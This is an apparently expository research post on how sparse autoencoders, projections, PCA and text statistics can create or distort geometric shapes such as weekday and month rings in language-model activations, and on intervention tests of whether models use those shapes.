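A sparse autoencoder can split a single feature in half. If a feature varies along a line from −1 to 1, one latent can reconstruct the positive half, but the negative half needs a second latent pointing the opposite way. The two directions have a cosine similarity of −1, so a method that groups latents by similarity will probably separate them. Each group's plot then shows only half the line, with no sign of the other half.

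Dropping inputs that activate no latent in the group can also leave gaps in the plot. If the threshold in the three-latent example rises to 0.6, about 11% of the circle activates no latent. These inputs are always the ones farthest from the decoder directions, so the plot loses the same three stretches of the ring. When researchers know the concept's inputs in advance, they can check for such gaps by counting how many inputs the procedure dropped at each value of the concept.

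### How the design of the SAE matters

SAE designs differ mainly in how the encoder determines which latents are active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares designs by their latents' receptive fields, where a latent's receptive field is the set of all activations on which it is active.

The receptive field of a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK latent is active when its value is among the k largest, so its receptive field consists of pyramid-shaped regions that widen with distance from zero. TopK latents suit concepts that differ in angle. They also suit concepts that all have the same number of dimensions, since k is the same for every input.

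Hindupur and colleagues also propose a design called SpaDE, which gives each latent a prototype, a point in the activation space, and computes

z = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − w_i‖²)

where w_i is the prototype of latent i and λ is a scaling factor. Sparsemax turns a list of numbers into non-negative values that add up to one, many of them zero. Latents with prototypes close to the activation therefore get the largest values.

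The same circle looks different under each of these designs. In the table, each design has three latents at the angles used above. For SpaDE, the prototypes and decoder vectors are three points on the circle.

| Encoder | Picture of the circle |
|---|---|
| ReLU, threshold 0.3 | A small triangle with an arm at each corner |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.3 | Three arms with three short pieces between them, all disconnected |
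| TopK, k = 1 | Three disconnected arms |
| SpaDE, λ = 1/3 | A plain triangle |

The JumpReLU picture has gaps that the activations don't have, because a latent's value jumps from 0 to 0.3 as soon as it passes the threshold.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the designs on clusters of points in a plane, with some clusters closer to zero than others. They scored each latent with F1, which is 1 if the latent is active on all of a cluster's points and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 for a cluster close to zero that no straight line could separate. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both.

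A second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. A TopK SAE with a small k might therefore reconstruct a circle well but flatten a shape with more dimensions.

SpaDE did well partly because Hindupur and colleagues designed it to handle these difficulties, and they don't claim that it is the best SAE in general. Their tests used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas an activation in a language model usually contains many concepts at once. When Bhalla and colleagues trained SpaDE on Llama 3.1 8B, it explained about 62% of the variance, while all the SAEs with more common designs explained at least 84%.

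SpaDE has trouble with activations that combine several features. Suppose an activation is the sum of a weekday and a time of day. SpaDE reconstructs it as a weighted average of prototypes, so each prototype has to represent a combination such as "Monday morning", and no subset of prototypes represents the weekday alone. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if the two features occupy perpendicular subspaces and the prototypes represent the combined shape accurately, the prototypes cannot lie close to the weekday circle unless the time of day contributes almost nothing. A plot of the prototypes would therefore show the combined shape, even if the model stores the two features separately.

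In Bhalla and colleagues' receptive-field plots for the days of the week, TopK SAEs divided the space by angle and standard SAEs along straight lines, which fits this analysis. But these plots colour each point by its strongest latent, so a sharp border appears where one latent overtakes another, even if both are active on both sides with values such as 0.51 and 0.49. The borders show how the SAE divides the space, but the model doesn't necessarily treat the two sides differently.

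### Random seeds and size

Even with a fixed design, training with a different random seed can rotate the star's three directions without changing the loss. The star's arms might then be where the first run had notches.

If the arms move from one seed to the next, they probably come from the SAE, but if they stay in place, the activations may be concentrated there. Other details can recur with every seed and still come from the SAE. For example, any three latents with this threshold and spacing produce a star with three arms, so the number of arms could be the same for every seed even if the activations have no arms. Changing the number of latents is the better test, because the arms disappear by the time there are twelve.

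An SAE's size can also determine whether there is a shape to plot. In one pair of SAEs, the smaller has 768 latents, including one for weekdays in general. In the larger, which has 49,152 latents, this latent splits into separate ones for Monday, Tuesday and the other days. A subset reconstruction from the single weekday latent could only be a ray, but one from the seven separate latents can be a ring.

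### Plots of decoder directions

The weekday latents also show how plotting decoder directions alone can mislead. The general weekday latent points close to the average of the seven day latents, and three other latents each respond to several days. On a map of all eleven latents, the day latents form an uneven seven-pointed figure, the three multi-day latents form a much smaller triangle, and the general latent is a single point.

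The three nested figures on the map may only reflect how many days each latent covers. On an even ring, the average of three neighbouring days is only 75% as far from the centre as each day is, and the average of all seven is at the centre. Averaging is therefore a simpler explanation for the figures than the model having three nested kinds of weekday.

Such a decoder map shows neither how often each latent is active nor the effect of the encoder. The ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders in the table above produce different pictures of the circle, but their decoder maps are identical.

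Even so, the positions of decoder directions are not arbitrary. In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Mendel imagines explaining an activation space to someone by listing what each latent means and when it is active, without giving its direction. The listener then builds a copy with directions chosen at random, almost perpendicular to one another. Mendel argues that this copy would contain much less information than the original and be less usable by a model. It would lose the order of the weekdays, for example.

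Mendel's other evidence is that UMAP plots of latent directions have rich structure, and that when a latent splits in a larger SAE, the positions of the new latents are closely related to their meanings. If descriptions of the latents captured everything important, their directions should look like random noise on a UMAP plot.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that decoder directions are not privileged evidence of a manifold's layout. Two perpendicular latents that capture a circle could equally well represent a filled disc. If an SAE tiles a manifold, latents for neighbouring regions need not point in similar directions. When they compared measures for grouping latents, decoder similarity also failed to separate latents for different concepts, although that test used only nine latents.

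These positions are compatible, because directions can contain information without showing the shape that the activations form. Mendel allows for something like this. A space that places sentences by meaning would contain clusters for blue things and for boats, but the clusters would result from how the space was organised and would not fully describe it. Decoder directions may similarly be a by-product of a geometry that researchers have yet to describe.

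If seven weekday labels were scattered at random around a ring on a decoder map, they would have a 1 in 360 chance of being in calendar order, in either direction. A ring in the right order is therefore good evidence that the directions reflect the calendar, provided the researcher did not search many maps to find it. A map without a ring is only weak evidence against a circular feature.

### Checking for the encoder's influence

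The simplest check is to project the raw activations onto the plane of the plot and compare the two pictures. In the star example, this would reveal the circle. The comparison is harder to interpret when the SAE plot shows a ring and the raw activations form a shapeless cloud. The SAE may have removed other features that were hiding the ring, or it may have created the ring. Averaging the raw activations for each known value, as Gurnee and colleagues did for character counts, helps distinguish these explanations because unrelated features tend to average out.

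Researchers can also test the encoder on a known shape. They could replace the feature's part of real activations with points spaced evenly around a circle, run the SAE and plot the usual subset reconstruction. If a perfect circle comes out with three arms, arms in the original plot are not evidence about the model. Repeating the test with a shapeless cloud of the same size would show whether the encoder tends to produce rings or clusters where there are none.

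Random groups of latents, like those Levinson used, provide a baseline for searches. They should match the real groups in size and in how often they are active, since a rarely active group has fewer points and may look tidier. If 2% of random groups produce an equally convincing ring, a search through 1,000 groups would find about 20 such rings by chance.

A more demanding control is to train an SAE on the same network with random weights. Researchers have run a similar check on attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to a vision model's output. Fel and colleagues note that some of these methods' explanations persist when the model's weights are randomised, so those explanations cannot be faithful accounts of what the model learned. Similarly, if an SAE gives the same picture for a random network as for the trained one, the picture is not evidence of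 anything the network learned.

How much this control can show depends on the concept. An untrained language model gives each token a random vector, so the vectors for the seven days are about equally far apart and have no calendar order, and a ring of days in the correct order would be surprising. By contrast, pictures of a curve rotated through 360 degrees already form a closed loop in their pixel values, because the last picture matches the first. A random vision network may well preserve that loop, so a ring found there might come from the images rather than the SAE.

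### Autoencoders built from subspaces

Another response is to change the autoencoder so that it is less likely to break up a shape. The block-sparse featurizers of Fel and colleagues, which did well on synthetic shapes, select whole blocks of directions instead of single latents. Two of the three designs keep only the k blocks with the largest ‖z_g‖, where z_g is the vector of values for block g. Rotating the axes within a block doesn't change this length, so the selection depends on the block's subspace and not on which directions span it.

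A block with two perpendicular directions handles the circle easily. An input at angle θ has the values (cos θ, sin θ), whose length is 1 at every angle, so the block treats all parts of the circle alike. The third design, Group Lasso, applies a threshold t to the length:

z_g → max(0, 1 − t/‖z_g‖) z_g

With t = 0.3, every point moves from a radius of 1 to 0.7, so the threshold that earlier turned the circle into a star now only shrinks it.

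Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that an ordinary SAE did worse on the synthetic shapes, even when they compared its best few directions with one block containing the same number. But an SAE may tile a shape with more latents than this comparison included.

Fel and colleagues also modified SMixAE, another design with multidimensional units, to allow negative values and select whole blocks by length. Making both changes at once raised its score from 0.71 to 0.85. This supports the idea that these choices matter but does not show how much each contributed.

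For real activations, where the true shapes are unknown, the test was how many bits it would take to describe an activation to a chosen accuracy. The total includes the bits needed to name the active units, give their values, correct the remaining error and store the directions. Naming eight active blocks out of 4,096, each with three directions, takes about 81 bits, while naming 24 active latents out of 12,288 takes about 247. Larger blocks need more values, however, so they reduce the total only if they save enough bits elsewhere.

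In the vision model DINOv3, the version with perpendicular directions in each block gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. The version without that restriction did best with one to three, so single directions were sometimes good enough. Fel and colleagues are more confident that blocks help in general than that any particular block size is best.

They also measured how many dimensions each block used. The average stayed around three, even when blocks had room for sixteen. The Goodfire post concludes that most concepts in vision models appear to be multidimensional. That may be true, but block-sparse featurizers can also be biased towards putting several features that often occur together into the same block, because an active block counts only once. Two independent features could then fill a plane and look like one two-dimensional feature. Counting dimensions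 cannot rule this out, but the irreducibility tests of Engels and colleagues might.

The clearest result comes from InceptionV1, whose curve-detecting neurons each cover a narrow range of orientations. Ordinary SAE latents fill most of the gaps between these neurons, but each latent still covers only some orientations. Fel and colleagues found one block that was active at every orientation. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, 59% of the variance in the block's output came from a component, or harmonic, that went round once, 18% from one that went round twice and 12% from one that went round three times.

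An encoder can create harmonics like these. In the star example, the input is a pure circle, but about a quarter of the variance in the output comes from a component that goes round twice. To check for this effect, Fel and colleagues passed a pure circle through their trained block. Without noise, the output contained no higher harmonics. With noise matched to the real data, the second and third harmonics each accounted for only 0.04% of the variance. The block was active at every orientation, so its output was a linear function of its input, and a linear function cannot create new harmonics.

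However, the block changed their proportions. In the network's raw response to curves, the component that goes round once accounts for 44% of the variance, and the one that goes round twice accounts for 26%. The block's picture is therefore somewhat closer to a plain circle than the raw response is.

Fel and colleagues also rendered twelve objects under a moving artificial sun and ranked DINOv3's blocks by how closely they followed the lighting. One block's length matched the scene's brightness at every height of the sun, and another block tracked the cast shadows. Some agreement was expected, because they had chosen the blocks for following the lighting. A block's length is also a single number, so the brightness result doesn't depend on the block being multidimensional.

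The method assumes that each feature fits in a flat subspace with few dimensions, and that one block size suits every feature. Fel and colleagues suspect that it would fit language or video poorly if applied directly, much as an ordinary SAE fits curved features poorly. For example, the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku bends through about six dimensions, so a three-dimensional block could not contain it.

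## Shapes that come from the projection, the search and the statistics of text

Plots from a perfect SAE would be free of the distortions described so far, but they could still mislead. Researchers have to project the activations into two dimensions, and they usually choose the published plot from many candidates. Even an accurate plot of an ordered ring may reflect little more than which words appear together in the training text.

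### A ring in almost any plane

A circle of radius ρ in the activation space consists of the points ρ(u cos θ + v sin θ), where u and v are perpendicular vectors of length one. A projection P is linear, so it moves these points to

ρ(Pu cos θ + Pv sin θ)

This is an ellipse, with the points in the same order as before. If Pu and Pv lie along one line, the circle flattens into a line segment, like a plate seen edge-on, but this almost never happens when the plane is picked at random.

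If a model stores weekdays in a ring, and the prompts differ only in the weekday, a decoder-subspace projection will show a ring for almost any group of latents, even a group for Arabic script. In GPT-2 Small, 25 randomly oriented decoder directions would keep about 3% (25/768) of the ring's variance. The ring would shrink to about 18% of its size, but plotting software would enlarge it to fill the frame. It would also look fairly round, with its short axis typically about 80% as long as its long one.

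Random groups of latents are the control here, as they are the baseline for searches. The plots may look alike, so it is more useful to compare how much of the ring's variance each group keeps. A group that spans the weekday plane should keep nearly all of that variance. Subset reconstruction is less vulnerable to this error because latents that are inactive on weekdays add nothing to the reconstruction.

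A plane chosen by PCA can show a ring edge-on. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that combined 22 clock times with the seven days of the week. The first principal component followed the clock time, while the weekday ring lay in the second and third. The clock-time direction was 88 degrees from the weekday plane, so a plot of the first two components would have shown the ring edge-on.

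### Why PCA puts the week in order

PCA can produce an ordered circle from data with very little structure. Suppose the dot product between the activations for two days depends only on how far apart the days are in the week. It is 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.2 for days three apart. These four values determine the plot, apart from its rotation and reflection.

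PCA can work from the seven-by-seven table of these dot products by finding its eigenvectors, which are the patterns that the table only rescales. One candidate is a wave that goes round k times a week, giving day j the value cos(2πkj/7). Multiplying the table by this wave gives, for day i,

Σ_j s(i − j) cos(2πkj/7) = λ_k cos(2πki/7)

where s is the similarity and

λ_k = 1 + 2[0.6 cos(2πk/7) + 0.3 cos(4πk/7) + 0.2 cos(6πk/7)]

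The wave keeps its form because days equally far before and after day i are equally similar to it, so their sine terms cancel. The same is true of the sine wave with that k, so the eigenvectors come in pairs.

| Times round per week (k) | Eigenvalue | Variance held by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | Removed by centring |
| 1 | 1.25 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 11% |

The first two components are therefore the cosine and sine that complete one cycle over the week. They put day j at 0.60 × (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)), which spaces the days evenly around a circle in calendar order. Any other similarities that fall steadily with distance around the week would put the same circle first. If all pairs of different days were equally similar, the six remaining eigenvalues would be equal, each pair of components would hold 33% of the variance, and PCA would not determine an order for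 the days.

Nothing in this calculation involves a continuous variable or arithmetic with days. Neighbouring days only have to be more alike than distant ones.

The plot also exaggerates the differences in distance between days. Days three apart are 2.25 times as far from each other as neighbouring days in the plot, but only 1.41 times as far in the full space, because the plot leaves out a third of the variance. Real rings are a little less regular than this one. Gupta and colleagues measured angles of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, where even spacing would give 51.

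### Arches

Years have an order but do not repeat, and PCA tends to bend them into an arch. For example, take five years spaced 25 years apart, with dot products of 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at increasing separations. PCA gives these positions:

| Year | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −0.61 | 0.40 |
| 1925 | −0.48 | −0.12 |
| 1950 | 0 | −0.56 |
| 1975 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| 2000 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

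The first component puts the years in order. The second is high at both ends and low in the middle, so the plot is U-shaped. The curve bends because the similarity between years levels off as the gap between them grows. In the full space, 1900 is only 13% further from 2000 than from 1950, although the interval is twice as long, so the years can't lie on a straight line.

Statisticians call this shape a horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, trace its discovery to archaeologists' problem of putting finds in order and mention hundreds of later examples. In one, ecological data from Belgium formed a horseshoe that closely followed altitude.

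Their own data were 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They measured how often each pair of members disagreed, then converted this into a dissimilarity that levels off for pairs who disagree a lot. Multidimensional scaling, which places points so that the distances between them match a table of dissimilarities, produced two horseshoes, split by party. PCA on the votes themselves gave a similar picture.

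To explain the horseshoe, Diaconis and colleagues modelled the politicians as evenly spaced points on a line from left to right. Scaling would recover the straight line if the distances between all pairs were accurate, but it produces a horseshoe when only the distances between nearby points are informative. Position along the curve is only a rough guide to the variable, since the most extreme politicians in the real data sat slightly inside the tips.

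An arch is therefore good evidence of an order, but it doesn't show that the second component is a separate variable, such as "distance from the middle of the century". An arch can also look like a ring with a piece missing, which might suggest that the model treats years as cyclic. The gap between the ends helps to distinguish an arch from a cycle. In the example, the gap is about twice the distance between neighbours, whereas on a true cycle the first and last points would be as close as any other neighbours. The twentieth-century years that Engels and colleagues plotted for GPT-2 probably form an arch of this kind.

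Similar problems arise in neuroscience, where researchers use PCA to summarise recordings of brain activity. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) comment on a paper by Shinn about such misleading patterns. They warn that methods like PCA optimise particular statistical properties of the data, and that the result need not match the most intuitive explanation.

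### How many pictures someone looked at

Seven days can go round a ring in 360 different orders, so the chance of finding them in calendar order is 1 in 360, as mentioned earlier. Twelve months can go round in 19,958,400 orders. If a researcher names one plane in advance and finds the months in calendar order there, chance is not a plausible explanation.

Looking at more planes raises the odds of finding the order by chance. The first four principal components give six possible pairs to plot, so the chance of finding the weekdays in order in at least one of them could be as high as 1 in 60. Across all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, there are 72 planes and the chance could reach 20%, which is enough to weaken a claim about weekdays. For the months, the chance would still be below 1 in 277,000, so searching by eye hardly affects a claim about them.

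These figures also assume that the researcher would have accepted only calendar order. Words can be ordered by length, frequency or spelling too, and each additional order the researcher would have considered meaningful raises the chance of finding one.

An unnamed shape has no such count to compare with, because the viewer sees the shape first and then looks for a concept to fit it. Viewing more planes per group also turns up more striking shapes by chance. If one plane in 1,000 looked striking by chance, six planes from each of the roughly 2,500 groups that Engels and colleagues inspected would yield about 15 such shapes. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the field uses its terms loosely, and describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope.

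As a simple precaution, the researcher can divide the text in two, choose the group, the plane and the name using one half, and then plot the other half without changing those choices. Patterns that arose by chance in the first half should disappear, but any with a systematic cause will remain, even if that cause is the SAE or the text.

### Circles in word counts

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found the circle of months without using a language model. They took passages from Wikipedia and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. January shared passages with February and December more often than with August. When they ran PCA on the twelve columns for the months, the months formed a circle.

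They then trained a small non-sparse autoencoder to compress each list of words into 1,000 numbers and rebuild the list from them. It stands in for the language model, which also has to fit many concepts into fewer dimensions. The vectors it learned for the months formed the same circle, and "Christmas" lay in the direction of December.

This layout is useful when the network has few dimensions to work with. Overlapping vectors normally interfere with each other, but if two words often appear together, the presence of one helps the network reconstruct the other. The network barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the list, but the R² for "Beatles" was above 0.5 when the word appeared with its usual context.

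The circle disappeared when the networks had more space. In a simpler test with twelve cyclically correlated variables, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the variables in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, the variables formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each variable had its own perpendicular direction. In the networks trained on Wikipedia, the months stopped forming a ring at a size where Roman numerals were still in order. A missing ring may therefore mean only that the network had room to keep the values apart. Prieto and colleagues also found that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours the shared layout.

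Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain such shapes with a more general version of the seven-day calculation. They study word embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector learned from how often pairs of words appear near each other. The principal components of these vectors come from a table with entries

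M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j appear together, and P_i and P_j are their individual frequencies. An entry is positive if the two words appear together more often than chance would predict.

For months, the entries depend mainly on the time between the two months, so the eigenvectors are again waves. In Wikipedia, the association falls roughly exponentially with time. The wave that goes round n times a year then has a variance proportional to

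1/(1 + (πnσ)²)

where σ is the time over which the association falls to about 37% of its starting value, measured in half-years. If σ is 0.5, or three months, the once-a-year wave has about three times the variance of the twice-a-year wave. This is why the first two components show a plain circle and the later ones add ripples, much like the ringing in the character-count curve. For historical years, which don't repeat, the theory gives an open curve. Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal representations of a large language model, and found close agreement with both.

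When Karkada and colleagues removed every month–month entry from a co-occurrence table covering 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The order can be recovered from how often each month appears with seasonal words. "Ski", for example, appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. A few strongly seasonal words were enough, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

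The theory does not yet explain why, when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the circle of months became rounder as the activations passed through a language model's layers. A word embedding gives "May" the same vector whether it means the month or the verb, but a language model can use the context.

In both studies, the circle is present in the learned vectors and was not produced by PCA or an SAE, but what it means is an open question. Neither the compression network nor the word embeddings had to perform any calendar task, so a model can acquire a ring of months without ever using it to work out a date.

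Prieto and colleagues contrast such rings with "value-coding" features, where a network represents a quantity because its task requires it. They trained one network to output the direction from one US city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so there were no correlations between cities to learn, yet the network's vectors contained a map. The network's original accuracy was 98%. It fell to 93% when they kept only the part of the vectors that encoded the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed that part.

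One test is whether a shape follows the patterns of co-occurrence in the data. If it doesn't, as with the cities, the task is more likely to be the cause. If it does, the test is less informative, because a language model might learn a ring from the text and also compute with it. Still, PCA on word counts takes little compute and is a useful baseline for any plot of named concepts. An SAE trained on a network with random weights can't replace this baseline, because such a network has learned nothing from the text.

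### Scoring a shape against its rivals

Researchers can also test shapes more formally. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, propose a method that scores how well a named shape fits the activations:

1. Give each input a numerical label, such as its day of the year scaled to run from 0 to 1.
2. Define a shape by the distances it implies between labels. For a line, the distance is the difference δ between the labels. For a circle, it is 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)).
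3. Use multidimensional scaling to place the labels at those distances.
4. Using part of the data, fit a linear map W from the activations to these positions.
5. Measure the error on the remaining data.

The error, called stress, is

S = Σ(‖Wx_i − Wx_j‖ − d_ij)² / Σ d_ij²

where d_ij is the distance that the shape implies for inputs i and j. A stress of 0 is a perfect fit. The last step needs new data because a linear map with thousands of inputs is very flexible. Seven points in general position can be mapped to any arrangement in a plane, including all 360 orders, so a good fit on the training data would mean nothing.

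Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes on eight tasks, using prompts that described three people and asked questions such as who did something first. The table gives the stress for four of these shapes in Llama 3.2 3B, converted from the reported logarithmic scores.

| Shape | Dates in the year | Events of the twentieth century | Times of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
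| Semicircle | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Line | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Separate clusters | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The best-fitting shapes are sensible. Dates and times of day fit a circle, while historical events fit a semicircle, as expected if ordered values tend to form an arch. These fits were fairly consistent across models from different companies.

The margins between the best shapes are small. In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a different part of the data, the best shape usually did about as well as the next one to three. Tiblias and colleagues then resampled the data 500 times, and the best shape was significantly better on every task except one. Resampling makes the averages more precise but adds no new prompts, so it supports the ranking for these prompts. A difference between 0.10 and 0.12 is still small.

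The exception was a task that divided dates into warm and cold months. With only two labels, almost any shape fits equally well, and six of the seven had identical scores.

Stress values are easier to judge against those for shuffled labels. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B, shuffling raised the stress of the circle from 0.05 to 0.43 for dates, but only from 0.35 to 0.38 for times of day. A circle was the best fit among the candidate shapes for times of day in that model, yet it fitted the real labels barely better than shuffled ones. Tiblias and colleagues took these measurements at the end of the prompt, but they did find a clear circle at the token for the time itself.

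A low stress does not rule out other shapes. The method compares only the shapes it is given. It also selects three dimensions out of thousands, and the stress does not measure how much of the activations' variance those three contain. Fitting a circle means predicting the cosine and sine of the date from the activations, which may work even if the full set of points looks quite different from a circle.

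Karkada and colleagues' theory may explain why several shapes can fit almost equally well. If the activations contain many waves of different frequencies, one combination traces a circle and another approximates a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe can recover position from such waves, with a squared error roughly inversely proportional to the number of components used. Tiblias and colleagues also suggest that a model may contain several valid geometries at once.

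A good fit does not guarantee good answers, either. Qwen 2.5 3B had the lowest stress of any tested model for the circle of dates (about 0.04) but answered only 36% of the date questions correctly, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three names. Llama 3.2 3B had twice the stress and answered 81% correctly.

Tiblias and colleagues also added noise to Llama's activations. Noise in just two of the dimensions that their method found lowered the model's accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model evidently relies on those two dimensions. However, noise in them makes dates harder to tell apart whatever shape the dates form, so accuracy could drop just as much if the model didn't use the circle.

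## Whether the model uses the plotted shape

A plot shows where a model's activations lie, but not whether later layers depend on their position. The plot would look the same if those layers did not use the plane that contains the weekday circle. To find out whether they do, researchers change an activation, run the rest of the model and see how the answer changes.

Tiblias and colleagues used noise, which can only show that a set of dimensions matters. Moving an activation from Monday's place on the circle to Thursday's is a more specific test, because it should produce a particular new answer if the model uses the circle.

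### Two calendar tasks

Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Pairing each of the seven days with durations of one to seven days gives 49 prompts, and the same design for months gives 144. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than all the others.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
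| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 has clear circles for days and months but does no better than chance at arithmetic with them, so having a circle is evidently not enough to do the arithmetic. GPT-2 may use the circles for something else, such as predicting which words follow "December".

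Mistral's errors don't reveal its method either. It answered every one-day and two-day question correctly but got every seven-day question wrong, although the answer to a seven-day question is the starting day. Of its 18 errors, 13 were one day too early. Either a rotation around the circle that fell slightly short or an imprecise sum could produce this pattern.

### Moving a point around the circle

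The intervention changes the activation at the token for the starting day, in one layer at a time:

1. Record this activation for all the prompts and find its first five principal components.
2. Fit a linear map from these five numbers to a circle, with day k at c(k) = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).
3. Pick a different day, k′, and put the activation at that day's point on the circle.
4. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts.
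5. Let the model finish, and compare its scores for the original answer and the new one.

In symbols, the new activation is

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c(k′) − PWx̄)

where x̄ is the average activation, W extracts the five components, P is the fitted map and P⁺ is its pseudoinverse. Only the label of the new day enters the formula, so the method doesn't copy anything from a prompt that contains that day.

The scores are logits, which the model converts into probabilities. The result of a trial is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so a negative result means the new answer is now more likely. A result of −2 means it is about seven times as likely as the original. Engels and colleagues averaged the results over 294 trials for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

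In the early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, moving the point on the circle changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt. After that, changing the original token has little effect on the answer.

### What the averaging does

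Averaging the rest of the activation removes other information about the original day. Suppose the circle adds 2 to the logit of the answer it indicates, and the rest of the activation adds 3. If researchers move only the circle from Monday to Thursday, the original answer's logit is still higher by 1. If they also replace the rest with its average, the new answer's logit is higher by 2. The second result shows that the circle can determine the answer when the rest of the activation doesn't favour a different one, but not that it does so in normal use.

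Another experiment by Engels and colleagues provides some evidence of such competition. They replaced all five components and left the rest of the activation unchanged, which usually had less effect than their circular intervention. The five components include the plane of the circle, so replacing them should have been enough to change the day. The weaker effect suggests that the rest of the activation still encoded the original day and shifted the answer back towards it.

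Averaging alone cannot produce a negative score, though. If it erased the day and nothing replaced it, the answer would no longer depend on the starting day. Each pair of days appears in both orders across the trials, so the differences would cancel and the average would be zero. A clearly negative score must therefore come from the new point on the circle.

Moving points between seven positions in the plane tests whether the plane encodes the day of the week, but it doesn't test whether the model depends on their circular arrangement. The result could be the same if the later layers distinguished the seven positions without using their order.

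Engels and colleagues also tested 2,100 positions at layer 5 of Mistral 7B, using 100 angles and distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. This result is hard to reconcile with a straight scale from Monday to Sunday, but it doesn't require the model to rotate anything. If each day had its own direction and the later layers picked the one closest to the point, the answer would also depend only on the angle.

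### Testing the plane from the autoencoder

The map in these experiments came from the arithmetic prompts, not from an SAE. To test the geometry found with an SAE, Engels and colleagues used the weekday plane they had found by clustering SAE latents at layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They projected the raw activations onto this plane, fitted a map from the plane to the circle, and repeated the intervention. They also applied the layer 8 maps to nearby layers without refitting them.

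| Map fitted at layer 8 | Score at layer 8 | Score at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| In the plane found with the SAE | −2.01 | −2.32 |
| In the first five components of the activations | −2.58 | 0.029 |

At layer 8, the SAE plane did nearly as well as the map that could use all five components. At layer 6, the SAE plane still worked, but the five-component map scored almost exactly zero, as if it had put no usable day into the activation. Engels and colleagues call this "intriguing evidence" that the SAE may find truer, or at least more robust, features than their own fitting method.

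A likely reason is that the SAE was trained on over a billion tokens of varied text, while the other map was fitted to 49 similar prompts and may have relied on details specific to layer 8. However, this result comes from one plane in one model, and robustness across neighbouring layers is only indirect evidence that a feature is real.

The result answers the earlier worry that a projection can show a ring in almost any plane. A random plane in Mistral's 4,096-dimensional activation space would contain only about 0.05% of the ring's variance, and moving a point around such a small ring should hardly affect the answer. The SAE plane must contain a substantial part of what the model uses to identify the day.

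The intervention is weaker evidence about the individual latents, because it used the plane they helped to find but not their activation values. A different group of latents spanning the same plane would have given the same result.

### Llama adds in base 10

Engels and colleagues also looked for the answer at the last token. At layer 25 of Mistral 7B, they subtracted everything that the starting day or the duration could predict separately. What remained formed a clear circle, with the answers in calendar order. They suggested that the models might add angles, as small networks trained on modular arithmetic do, using identities such as

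cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a different method in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

They located the addition with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a subspace until copying the part of the activation in that subspace from one prompt to another has the expected effect. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

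Just before the neurons of layer 18 act on the last token, copying the starting month, day or hour gave the expected answer in 93% to 99% of test pairs. Just after they act, this worked about 80 percentage points less often for months. At that point, copying the answer worked instead, in 85% of pairs for months and 98% for weekdays. The model therefore seems to combine its two inputs in layer 18.

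Feucht and colleagues found the calendar circle at the token for the starting day or month. But they could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs.

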